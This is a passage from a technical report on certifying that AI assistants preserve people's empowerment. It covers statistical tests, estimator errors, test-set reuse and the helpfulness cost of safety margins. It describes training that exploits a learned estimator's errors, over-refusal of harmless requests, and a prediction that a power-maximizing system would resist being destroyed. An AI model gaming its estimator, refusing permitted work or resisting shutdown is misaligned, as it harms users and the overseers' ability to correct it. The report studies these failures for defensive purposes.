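5. If the bound is at least τ, the designer deploys the assistant, and otherwise withholds it.

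*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI agents that modify themselves, though only a simulation supports it so far. Lonkar also requires the designer to fix the pass mark before seeing any test results.

### A held-out test with a learned cost

The closest published example for language models is High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025). It builds on an earlier method, Safe RLHF. Both methods train one model to score how helpful a response is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. They then maximize helpfulness while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost under a limit. HC-RLHF adds a stricter constraint during training and a test at the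 end.

It begins by splitting the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the constraint is

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√m

where B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of test prompts, and t and t′ are the matching values from Student's t-distribution, both about 1.3 at 90% confidence. The inflation is there because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same prompts, so the final version tends to look safer on them than it is.

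The algorithm then freezes the model, scores its responses to the test prompts, and calculates

upper bound = mean cost + t′ × (standard deviation) / √m

If the upper bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the designer can go back to an older model. If the average cost is roughly normally distributed, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit.

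For an empowerment floor, the signs reverse. Suppose the travel assistant's estimates average 1.3 bits with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the floor is 1.2 bits. With 100 test episodes, the lower bound is 1.197 bits, which is below the floor, so the designer has to withhold the assistant. With 400 episodes and the same average, the bound is 1.249 bits and the assistant passes.

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small language model, and it never returned an unsafe one. This is limited evidence of safety, because zero failures in 30 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. Every candidate also passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether it would reject an unsafe model. The candidates may all have passed because the training constraint adds a much larger safety margin than the test does. With batches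 of 32 responses and 4,000 test prompts, the training margin K is about 0.97 standard deviations, while the test's margin is only 0.02.

In another experiment, the team trained a larger model with both methods under five cost limits, where a lower limit is stricter.

| Cost limit | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | exceeded | exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

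Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this single trial is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The extra caution did not seem to make the model less helpful. A language model judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 of 100 new prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30.

### What the guarantee leaves out

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the average output of the learned cost model, which scores responses in both training and testing. More test prompts therefore reduce sampling error but not the cost model's error. If the travel assistant leaves people with 0.8 bits of empowerment but the estimator returns an average of 1.3, then 4,000 episodes give a lower bound of 1.28 bits. The assistant passes a floor of 1.2 bits even though the true value is below it.

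Learned cost models sometimes classify safe responses as unsafe and harmful ones as safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) shows that Safe RLHF's cost model responds more to alarming words than to meaning. When someone asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, a reply that advised calling a locksmith or waiting scored 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Harmful replies that avoid such words can be classified as safe. This is partly because the model learns mainly from comparisons. Five responses give ten pairs to compare but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so training the model to rank one safe response below another can raise the lower-ranked response's cost enough for it to count as unsafe.

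HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons, so its scores can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant, and a limit of zero does not correspond to any particular level of harm. A held-out test that uses the same model cannot detect such a shift, whether the model estimates cost or empowerment.

The guarantee also covers only the average, so some people could be far below the floor. It assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to get around a safety measure.

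### Certifying the decisions an optimizer returns

Thind and colleagues avoid this kind of error by using a simulator to check the decisions the optimizer returns against the true constraint. They call their method selected-risk calibration.

The method starts with a family of candidate margins:

margin at x = η × (1 − θ + θ × u(x) / typical u)

Here u(x) is the predicted size of the learned constraint's error at decision x, η sets the overall size of the margin, and θ sets how strongly the margin depends on the predicted error. At θ = 0 the margin is the same for every decision, and at θ = 1 it is proportional to the predicted error. If η is 0.3 bits and the predicted error is twice the typical one, the margin is 0.3 bits for θ = 0, 0.45 bits for θ = 0.5 and 0.6 bits for θ = 1.

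The method adjusts η so that each of the five margin shapes causes about the same preset loss in the objective. It solves 300 problems with each shape and locks the one with the fewest violations. It then solves 300 new problems with the locked margin and counts the violations.

The experiments targeted a selected risk of at most 12%. A margin with a true risk of 12% would produce 36 violations in 300 problems on average, but it could produce fewer by chance. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the binomial distribution, gives the highest risk still compatible with the observed count. The team planned to test 40 margins and wanted at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any of them, so it divided the 5% equally, giving each test an error allowance of 0.125%. With that allowance, the rule was to certify a margin if it had 19 violations or fewer. For a single margin with the whole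 5% allowance, the limit would have been 26.

Of the 40 margins, 28 passed certification. Thind and colleagues checked 22 of these on 200 unseen problems each, and the highest violation rate was 5%. They also checked eight of the rejected margins, which had violation rates of 13% to 20%. When they repeated the certification with new problems, 39 of the 40 decisions stayed the same. The exception had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second. Its rate over all 800 problems was 7%, so the rejection was probably overcautious.

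No margin shape was best in every case. The method chose a constant margin in 22 of 24 cases for the methane reactor but in none of 16 for the Williams–Otto chemical plant. A designer of an empowerment floor would therefore also have to test several shapes.

A separate experiment compared methods with equal budgets, without certification. It used a more flexible correction, fitted partly to errors at returned decisions. This correction led to no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons, and significantly fewer in 53. The table gives violation rates at the largest of three budgets.

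| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Conformal margin of Ovalle and colleagues | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| Same conformal margin, with the extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Ensemble of five models | 27% | 20% | 7% |

The extra data explain some of the advantage on the reactor, but not most of it on the other two benchmarks. On the water network, where the learned model was already accurate, the ensemble did slightly better. Lower budgets gave much less protection. In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and budget, the new correction's average violation rate was above 12%, so it would usually have failed certification.

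The certificate also depends on the mix of test problems. The team drew equally from five families, so an overall risk of 12% could mean 60% in one family and none in the other four. If the mix changes in use, the risk can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new mixes. For example, if a quarter of an assistant's tasks were of a kind not in the test, a certified 12% could become 37%.

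Certifying one margin took 1,800 checks against the true constraint, of which 1,500 were used to compare the five shapes and 300 for the certificate. That is feasible with a simulator. For an empowerment floor, each check means finding out whether a particular person in a particular situation has at least τ bits of empowerment.

### What can serve as the true value

In a small enough world, a program can calculate the true value of empowerment. Song and colleagues did this for their grid and Tower of Hanoi games, using transition probabilities for effective empowerment and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for the maximum. As they added boxes or disks, the AI players' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, so a designer has to calculate whichever of the two the floor refers to. Yang and colleagues' environment, Disempower-Grid, could be used for the same calculation with an assistant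 present, and a designer can set its grid size and the number of boxes, walls and goals. A simulated person with five actions has only 125 possible three-step sequences, so a program can try them all against the frozen assistant.

Small grid worlds are most useful for testing the whole training method. A designer can generate 300 layouts, train an assistant in each with the learned estimator, and count how many of the trained assistants let the person's true empowerment fall below the floor. A high count shows that training exploits errors in the estimator, but a low count is much weaker evidence that a deployed assistant would respect the floor, because grid worlds contain no ambiguous messages and no people who change their habits.

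Trials with real people can measure control directly. The designer gives each participant a goal chosen at random from k possible outcomes, hides it from the assistant, and records whether the participant achieves it. If the failure rate is e, a result called Fano's inequality gives

information from goal to outcome ≥ log₂ k − h(e) − e log₂(k − 1)

where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. The goal can affect the outcome only through what the participant does, so the right-hand side is also a lower bound on their empowerment, counting strategies that react to the assistant.

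Suppose 100 participants each try to book one of four hotels, and 95 succeed. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate is at most 10.2%, so the lower bound is 1.36 bits, which meets a floor of 1.2 bits. If the assistant logs each choice but always books the same hotel, about 25 participants succeed and the bound is zero. Because the designer picks the goals and so knows their entropy, the test avoids the ln N limit on estimating information from samples alone.

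The bound applies to average empowerment across the participants and situations tested. A designer who wants to certify particular situations has to repeat the trial in each one. At 100 trials per situation, 300 situations need 30,000 trials, and the 1,800 checks in selected-risk calibration would need 180,000. A trial with four goals can show at most 2 bits of empowerment, and it does not measure empowerment over any other outcomes.

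A failed trial does not always mean that the assistant took control away. In Song and colleagues' tests of AI agents on websites, estimated empowerment rose with success in three of four areas but not in online shopping, perhaps because the shopping tasks depended on reasoning about prices. People may also fail because a task is hard. Having some participants try the same goals without the assistant would help show whether the assistant or the task's difficulty caused the failures. Because participants are following instructions, their results do not show how much effective empowerment people have in ordinary use.

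The designer can also intervene on the person's actions. A test program can save an episode just before the person answers a question, run one copy with the answer "Hotel A" and another with "Hotel B", and check whether the bookings differ. This shows whether the answer affects the booking, which ordinary records may not. If the assistant usually predicts the person's choice correctly and books it without waiting for an answer, the recorded answers and bookings will usually match even though changing the answer has no effect. Interventions can use situations from real conversations, but the designer should run them in a copy of the environment or restrict them to harmless choices. They test only the alternatives that the program tries, and changing one answer does not show what someone could achieve over a longer conversation.

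If the constraint is a floor τ on the effective empowerment of single actions, testers can use the approximate upper bound in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* to reject an assistant with little effort, but not to approve one. An average bound well below τ is good evidence that the assistant breaks the floor.

### Stretching a small number of true measurements

True measurements are expensive, so a designer may want to combine a few hundred of them with thousands of estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for this called prediction-powered inference:

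corrected rate = estimated rate − (average error on the checked cases)

Suppose the estimator puts 5% of 10,000 test episodes below the floor. The designer then checks another 300 random episodes and finds that 27 are actually below it. The estimator flags 15 of the 300, 12 of them correctly. Its rate is therefore 4 percentage points too low, and the corrected figure is 9%. The standard error is 1.41 percentage points, compared with 1.65 from the 300 checks alone. Getting the same reduction without the estimator would take about 110 more checks, and a more accurate estimator would replace more. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests this kind of correction on 568 conversations about AI safety risks, using expert labels for 100 and only a language model's verdicts for the rest.

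A confidence interval has to allow for chance in both sets of data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides intervals that do, and shows how to divide the human-labelled sample to make them narrower.

Correcting an estimator for one assistant does not make it accurate for the next. Lonkar calls for a new calibration sample for every candidate assistant, because an update can change an agent's style or behaviour in ways that affect the evaluator's accuracy.

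### Why a test set wears out

If an assistant fails, its designer will probably retrain it and test it again. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe versions passes is 64%, even when each is tested on new data. HC-RLHF's guarantee covers one candidate and one test, so it no longer holds if the designer responds to "No Solution Found" by trying again until a version passes.

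Reusing the same test data can also make an assistant look safer than it is. Suppose an assistant violates the floor in 20% of situations, including about 60 of 300 test situations. If the designer reads those 60 cases and trains the assistant to handle them, the assistant may pass all 300 and still fail in nearly 20% of new situations. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) explains that standard statistical guarantees assume the choice of method does not depend on the data. If there are only a few rounds of testing, the designer can divide the data in advance and use a new part for each round.

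Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied a system that repeatedly modified a program for classifying land cover. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight modifications per round, all tested on the same 2,000 examples. When the system adopted whichever modification scored best, about 19% of the adopted changes brought no improvement on separate data. With 10,000 test examples, the share was still about 17%.

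Their method, REUSE, made no such mistakes in 30 runs at either size, and the final programs were about as good. REUSE tells the system only which modification, if any, was accepted, and withholds all scores. Later modifications can then depend on the test data only through the sequence of past decisions. REUSE divides its total error allowance among all the sequences that could have occurred, so later rounds need stronger evidence.

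A designer who stops at the first assistant that passes has a simpler problem, because the only possible history before each test is an unbroken series of failures. A total allowance of 5% can then give test number t an allowance of

5% / (t(t + 1))

For a 12% target and 300 situations, the assistant may have at most 24 violations on the first test, 22 on the second, 21 on the third and 18 on the tenth. So a designer can reuse the test set several times with only a modestly stricter limit, as long as nobody involved in training learns anything except "pass" or "fail". Lonkar recommends logging every use of the test data and whether any results reached the people or programs that modify the assistant.

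### Warning signs during training

A designer can often detect exploitation before the final test by running small checks during training. None of these signs is proof, but each is a reason to stop and measure empowerment another way:

- **Estimated empowerment rises, but people do not achieve more random goals.** Chittepu and colleagues describe the equivalent for learned rewards, where the score improves while the responses get worse.
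- **The estimate falls sharply on new episodes.** The decoder may have memorized its training data.
- **The Lagrange multiplier drops to zero soon after the assistant adopts a new behaviour.** The assistant may have found a real way to meet the floor, or one that the estimator overrates.
- **Error messages or irrelevant outcomes become more varied.** In Song and colleagues' web tests, one model left the test site in 40% of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it did poorly on the tasks.
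- **Estimates take impossible values.** An average below zero, or above the entropy of the available actions, shows that the estimator is wrong somewhere.
- **Estimates cluster just above the floor.** This is normal when the floor is active, but the designer should check those episodes first.

The goals and situations in these checks must differ from those in the final test. Once a designer has used a check to decide how to continue training, the assistant's result on it is no longer independent evidence.

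## What caution costs in helpfulness and how strict to be

A designer whose assistant fails its test can retrain it with a larger margin, but the assistant usually becomes less helpful. The Lagrange multiplier λ gives a first estimate of the loss:

helpfulness lost ≈ λ × margin

If λ is 4 reward points per bit, a margin of half a bit costs about 2 points.

### Where the price comes from

Let V(τ) be the highest reward that any policy can earn with a floor of τ. At the right λ, and without a duality gap,

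V(τ) = max over π of [R(π) + λ(E(π) − τ)]

A margin m raises the floor to τ + m. Any policy that meets the higher floor has E(π) − τ − m of at least zero, so adding λ times this surplus cannot lower its score. Therefore

V(τ + m) ≤ max over π of [R(π) + λ(E(π) − τ − m)] = V(τ) − λm

The loss in helpfulness is at least λm, and close to λm if λ hardly changes between the two floors. An empowerment floor can have a duality gap, and the loss can then be smaller than λm by up to the size of the gap.

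Suppose the travel assistant has a third behaviour. Booking everything scores 10 points and leaves the person 0.8 bits of empowerment, offering options scores 9.4 and leaves 1.8, and asking the person to approve every step scores 7.4 and leaves 2.3. Raising the floor then lowers the score by 0.6 points per bit up to 1.8 bits, and by 4 points per bit from 1.8 to 2.3. The table shows how many points a half-bit margin loses at different floors.

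| Floor | Floor plus margin | Estimated loss (λm) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 1.0 bits | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1.2 bits | 1.7 bits | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 bits | 2.0 bits | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 2.0 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.00 | no policy meets it |

The last row shows the estimate's most serious failure. When no policy meets the tightened floor, λ keeps rising until the assistant effectively maximizes estimated empowerment, and it may then prefer the board of useless toggles.

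### Measured costs

Thind and colleagues' reactor experiment shows how unevenly performance can fall as caution increases. They tightened a conformal margin in steps and recorded the objective (lower is better) and the coverage of the optimizer's decisions. Each range covers five runs.

| Target coverage of random inputs | Formula: decisions covered | Formula: objective | Neural network: decisions covered | Neural network: objective |
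|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53–71% | 23.4–33.0 | 19–60% | 21.9–30.7 |
| 95% | 58–78% | 23.7–33.3 | 46–74% | 22.3–31.1 |
| 98% | 63–80% | 24.3–33.9 | 46–84% | 23.4–31.4 |
| 99% | 100% | 29.4–39.5 | 76–96% | 23.6–31.7 |

Most of the 20% to 26% loss with the formula came in the last step, which was the only one that protected every decision. The neural network made the objective only 3.3% to 11.8% worse, but it did not protect every decision.

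Giving up more performance does not always improve safety either. In their certification study, Thind and colleagues tested three margins in each reactor run, each sacrificing more performance than the last. In one run, violations fell from 44 in 300 problems to 1 and then 0. In another, they fell only from 59 to 49 to 48, so the two larger margins helped little.

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* measured a similar trade-off in a task where a planner pushes a block towards a goal. The planner, TierCEM, samples many possible action sequences and filters them by one constraint after another, in an order that the designer chooses. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining sequence, TierCEM keeps those that violate it least. Applying the filters in 25 of 30 planning rounds, instead of none, cut workspace violations from 41.0% to 27.1% and left the block 3.8 pixels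 further from its goal. Applying them in all 30 rounds cut violations by another 6.2 percentage points but added another 8.1 pixels to the block's distance from the goal.

In the paper's navigation test, noisy distances made the planner too cautious, and it stalled 3.9 units from its goal. With a constraint model trained on only half of the workspace, it stalled 3.3 units away. With a wrong model of motion, it violated constraints but still came within 0.23 units of the goal, as close as with exact information. A designer who looked only at task performance would therefore worry about the noisy planner and miss the constraint violations.

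### Why a stricter constraint can look free

Chittepu and colleagues found no trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Their method imposes a stricter safety constraint than Safe RLHF, yet its responses got higher helpfulness ratings from both a language model and the reward model used in training. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored the stricter method's response higher in 70.2% of cases for one trained language model and 92.2% for another.

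Strictness itself can't raise the highest attainable reward. Any model that meets the stricter constraint also meets the looser one, so the best model under the looser constraint must do at least as well on the objective that both methods maximize. A likely explanation for the stricter method's higher score is that Safe RLHF's training stopped short of its best solution. The stricter method penalizes variable costs as well as high ones, which may have made training more stable. Its model may also have moved further from the original, which lowers its score on the objective but not its helpfulness rating. Each comparison appears to use one trained model per method, so luck could also account for part of the difference.

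The result suggests that caution in enforcing an empowerment floor may reduce helpfulness only slightly while training can still improve the assistant. It is weak evidence that a margin will continue to have so small an effect once a designer has trained the assistant well.

### Refusing harmless requests

An overcautious constraint can make an assistant refuse harmless requests, as some language models already do. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to reject harmful requests more often can also make it reject harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process".

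The best-known tests of over-refusal may no longer reveal much difference between models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models and found the classic tests close to saturated. Specialized requests are harder to judge. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biological research prompts, argues that the refusal rate alone ranks them wrongly. It includes 15 extra prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse, because otherwise a model that answers everything would look ideal.

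An empowerment floor needs the same two kinds of test. Some cases should leave the person well above the floor, to show how often the assistant holds back needlessly, and others should involve real losses of control. The designer should also record how much help the assistant withholds. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from a full answer, through partial help or a safe alternative, to shutting down the conversation. Its training method rewards a model both for answering helpfully and for not refusing harmless prompts.

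None of these studies measured empowerment. Refusing can reduce a person's empowerment, since they may have needed the help to keep an option open, and a count of refusals doesn't measure that loss.

### When doing nothing breaks the floor

Suppose a person can apply to any of four housing schemes, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment. Two of the schemes close tonight, and the person can't complete any application today without help. If the assistant does nothing, they will have 1 bit tomorrow, which violates a constraint that sets the floor at 1.5 bits. If the assistant can't complete an application in time either, every policy violates the constraint.

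TierCEM tested the physical version of this problem. A planner whose body stops instantly can always satisfy its constraints by standing still, but a body with momentum may violate them before it stops. In the test, the stopping distance at speed s was s²/2.4. With an obstacle 1.6 units ahead, a body moving at 1.4 needed 0.8 units to stop and avoided it. At 2.0 it needed 1.7 units and hit the obstacle, whatever the planner did.

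Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that requiring long-term human power never to fall, or never to fall below its starting value, may be impossible for the same reason. A designer can avoid this with a floor relative to a reference policy π₀:

E(π) ≥ E(π₀) − d

Here d is the largest permitted loss. If the assistant can behave exactly as π₀ does, some policy always meets the floor. A relative floor also suits estimators with an unknown constant offset, because the offset cancels when the designer subtracts one estimate from the other. Independent random errors don't cancel, so if each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25 bits, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.35 bits.

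If the designer recalculates the reference level of empowerment from each new situation and allows a loss of 0.1 bits a week, the person can lose a whole bit in ten weeks without the assistant violating the constraint. If the reference is what the person could do without the assistant, an assistant that makes them dependent lowers the level it has to maintain. Measuring what people could do before they started using the assistant avoids both problems, but the measurement goes out of date as their circumstances change.

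A comparison of totals can also hide losses. Yang and colleagues, for example, subtract any gains from the harm when they calculate bystander loss. A limit on that net figure would let an assistant take away someone's control over their medical appointments and make up for it with more choice of restaurants.

Another approach keeps the absolute floor where it is attainable and changes the goal where it isn't. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) calls a state feasible if some policy can satisfy the constraint at every step from there on. In feasible states, the agent maximizes reward within the constraint, and in infeasible ones it minimizes the size of future violations. For an empowerment floor, the test would be whether

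max over π of [min over later times t of E(sₜ)] ≥ τ

If the constraint could not be met, the assistant would raise the person's lowest future empowerment estimate as far as it could. This minimum should exclude the present. Otherwise, someone with no control now would score zero under every policy, and the assistant would have no reason to help them recover.

A failed training run does not prove that a floor is unattainable. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that two standard constrained methods exceeded their cost budgets on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot fell at least 12 times as often with one and at least 80 times as often with the other as it did with a method that intervenes to help it recover. Before lowering the floor τ, a designer should therefore check whether a simple hand-written policy meets it.

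Floors for different people can also conflict. If a manager and a colleague each need exclusive use of three rooms and there are only four, no assistant can give both the 1.58 bits that a choice of three rooms provides. TierCEM would resolve this by following an order of priority set by the designer. In a navigation test where reaching the goal required breaking one of two constraints, it reached the goal in all 40 runs and broke only the lower-priority constraint. A planner that treated the constraints jointly broke neither and never reached the goal. Setting an order makes the decision predictable, but the designer still has to justify giving someone the lowest priority.

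### Asking, falling back on a default, or abstaining

When no plan has a high enough pessimistic estimate of the person's empowerment, asking the person is often the option that reduces helpfulness least. Suppose the person gives one of two possible instructions, and the assistant mistakes it for the other 10% of the time. This leaves the person 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the assistant asks for the instruction twice, acts only when the two readings agree, and otherwise starts again, it acts wrongly in 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%, of cases. The person then has 0.90 bits but must answer 2.4 times on average instead of once. This works only if the misreadings are independent, since an assistant that always misunderstands a phrase will misunderstand it both times.

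Asking a person to confirm a command more times does not always help them. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case in which the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and an outcome loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. By their formula, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two.

The assistant can rely on a default policy when the person isn't available to answer, but only if that policy clears the floor by at least the margin. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its tightened constraint feasible by assuming that known policies satisfy the original limit with room to spare and setting a margin no larger than that room. For the travel assistant, offering options leaves 1.8 bits, so a floor of 1.2 allows margins of up to 0.6.

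A single default can be a poor choice in unfamiliar situations. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a paper on control systems, distinguishes a backup policy, which guarantees a return to a safe set of states, from a fallback, which the system checks only over a limited period. A system that relies on one fallback may be needlessly cautious or violate a constraint that another policy would have satisfied. An assistant could compare several defaults, such as offering options, saving a draft and handing the task to a human colleague.

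Abstaining means giving no help, or not deploying the assistant at all. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as safe by assumption. This assumption is reasonable for harmful text, because a model that returns nothing can't write any. But it is false for the person with the housing deadline, because getting no help can harm them. Reverting to an older assistant doesn't avoid this problem unless that assistant has passed the same test.

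### Buying back helpfulness

Reducing the estimator's error is often better than shrinking the margin relative to that error. Suppose the error σ is 0.25 bits, the margin is k = 2 times σ, and each bit of margin lowers helpfulness by about λ = 4 points. The margin then lowers helpfulness by about 2 points. Four times as much independent data would roughly halve a purely random error and recover about 1 point. The data should come from situations where the floor is active, because a more accurate estimate for a plan far above the floor wouldn't affect whether the plan is allowed.

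Wu and colleagues consider it impractical to control the gap between their cautious boundary and the true one through k alone, so during training CAL also uses a stable policy to collect data that bring the critics into agreement. For an empowerment floor, the new data must include independent measurements of control, since records alone won't correct an error that all the estimators share.

Varying the margin by situation can also help. Suppose σ is 0.1 bits in half of situations and 0.4 bits in the rest. With k = 2, a constant margin must be 0.8 bits to protect both halves, while a varying margin averages 0.5 bits. At 4 points per bit, the varying margin saves up to 1.2 points if the floor is active everywhere. The saving depends on knowing where the estimator is unreliable. When Thind and colleagues scaled a margin by predicted error on the Hanoi water network, violations stayed between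 42% and 44% even as the margin's cost quadrupled.

Restricting the optimizer to familiar decisions can also sacrifice a lot of performance. One rule in the same study kept decisions within the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region containing the data. In every reactor and chemical-plant run, it sacrificed more performance than the largest budget allowed the other methods. It still had more violations than Thind and colleagues' correction at 24 of 30 settings.

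The assistant can sometimes ask a question instead of applying a safety margin. Suppose a person has 2 bits of empowerment if their booking is refundable and 0.5 if it isn't. Under a robust constraint, the assistant would have to assume 0.5 unless it asked whether they bought a refundable ticket.

### Softly maximizing human power instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system with no floor and no separate helpfulness reward. It tries to increase human power, which they define by the goals a person could attain:

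power = log₂ (sum over goals g of C(g)^ζ)

C(g) is the probability that the person attains g if they want it, which the 2026 paper discounts for delay. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all and a ½ chance of attaining whichever one they want, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

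This measure accounts for human mistakes. Suppose a person is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular alternative. With six options, they succeed 60% of the time and have 1.1 bits of power. With 20, they succeed only 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits of power, although their empowerment is log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. A system that maximizes power would therefore offer six options rather than 20.

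The maximization is "soft" because the system chooses at random, with a preference for actions that lead to more power. In the 2026 version,

probability of action a ∝ 2^(βQ(a))

where Q(a) is the estimated long-term power after the action and β sets how strongly the system prefers higher values. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite partly because their measure will miss some aspects of power, which full maximization might drive to very undesirable values. Heitzig and Potham add that an action may only seem empowering because the model is wrong.

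Soft choice does reduce how much the system exploits noise. Among 100 equally good plans whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25 bits, the highest estimate is about 0.63 bits too high on average. A soft choice with β = 5 selects plans that are overestimated by only about 0.2 bits. The soft objective also responds gradually to errors. An error of 0.05 bits changes the odds of an action by 19%, whereas at a hard floor it can turn a forbidden plan into the chosen one. Because the system has no minimum to meet, its problem never becomes infeasible.

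The same randomness is a weakness when there are many bad options. Suppose one plan leaves people with 1 bit more empowerment than each of 100 unsafe plans would. With β = 5, each unsafe plan is 1/32 as likely to be chosen as the good one, but the system still has a 76% chance of choosing one of them. Reducing this to 5% requires a β of about 11, which makes the system exploit noise more. A hard floor with accurate estimates would reject all 100.

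Soft maximization also allows trades that a separate floor for each person would forbid. The proposal combines people's power in a way that protects those with the least. At the setting used in the 2025 paper, no gain for one other person who already has at least 1 bit can compensate for taking away someone's last bit, but large enough gains for two others can. The 2026 paper shows how to strengthen this protection. Making it hold against gains for 1,000 others would require raising the inequality parameter from 1 to about 10.

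The evidence so far consists of mathematical analysis and a small simulation. In five training runs, a robot that didn't know a person's goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. But the analysis also predicts that such a system would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because permanently losing its help would reduce their power.

A floor is the better starting point for a designer who must promise each person a minimum, since the soft objective doesn't guarantee one. The assistant could also combine the two by discarding plans whose pessimistic estimates are below the floor, then choosing randomly among the rest, with more helpful plans more likely to be chosen. This would make it less likely to pick overrated plans near the floor, but it would sometimes choose a less helpful plan.

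### Choosing τ and k

The floor τ sets how much control people should keep, and k sets how much doubt about the estimate the designer will tolerate. It helps to choose τ first.

1. **Translate τ into choices.** By the bound used for trials with hidden goals, four options that people can each obtain 95% of the time guarantee about 1.6 bits, and two such options guarantee 0.7. The travel assistant's 1.2 bits corresponds to four hotels with a success rate of about 86%. The designer also has to decide which outcomes count and whether the floor applies on average or in every state.
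2. **Find out what is attainable.** The designer measures empowerment without the assistant and under the most cautious policy available. If even that policy falls short of τ in some situations, those situations need a relative floor or a recovery goal.
3. **Trace the price.** Training at several floors without a margin gives the reward and λ at each. A sudden rise in λ warns that a margin there will cost more than the first-order estimate.
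4. **Measure the error near the floor.** The estimate of σ should come from independent measurements and include errors that all the estimators share. A consistent overestimate needs its own correction, because a multiple of σ may not cover it.
5. **Set a provisional k.** For 100 plans with independent normal errors and a 5% risk, k is 3.3. With σ = 0.15 bits the margin is 0.5, which raises the travel assistant's floor to 1.7 and costs 0.3 points. For 10,000 plans, k is 4.4 and the margin 0.66, which passes the point where the price jumps and costs 0.6 points.
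6. **Compare the price with the cost of better estimates.** Halving σ for the 10,000 plans would reduce the loss from 0.6 points to 0.2. Lowering τ to make room for the margin would cancel the protection that the margin provides.
7. **Let violations decide the final k.** For a trained policy, the provisional value is only a guess. The designer trains assistants with several values of k, measures their violations on one set of situations, and picks the most helpful assistant that meets the risk target. A fresh set then provides the final test.
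8. **Write down the fallback before the final test.** If the chosen assistant fails, the designer needs to know whether people will get an older assistant, a human helper or nothing, and how much control each of these would leave them.
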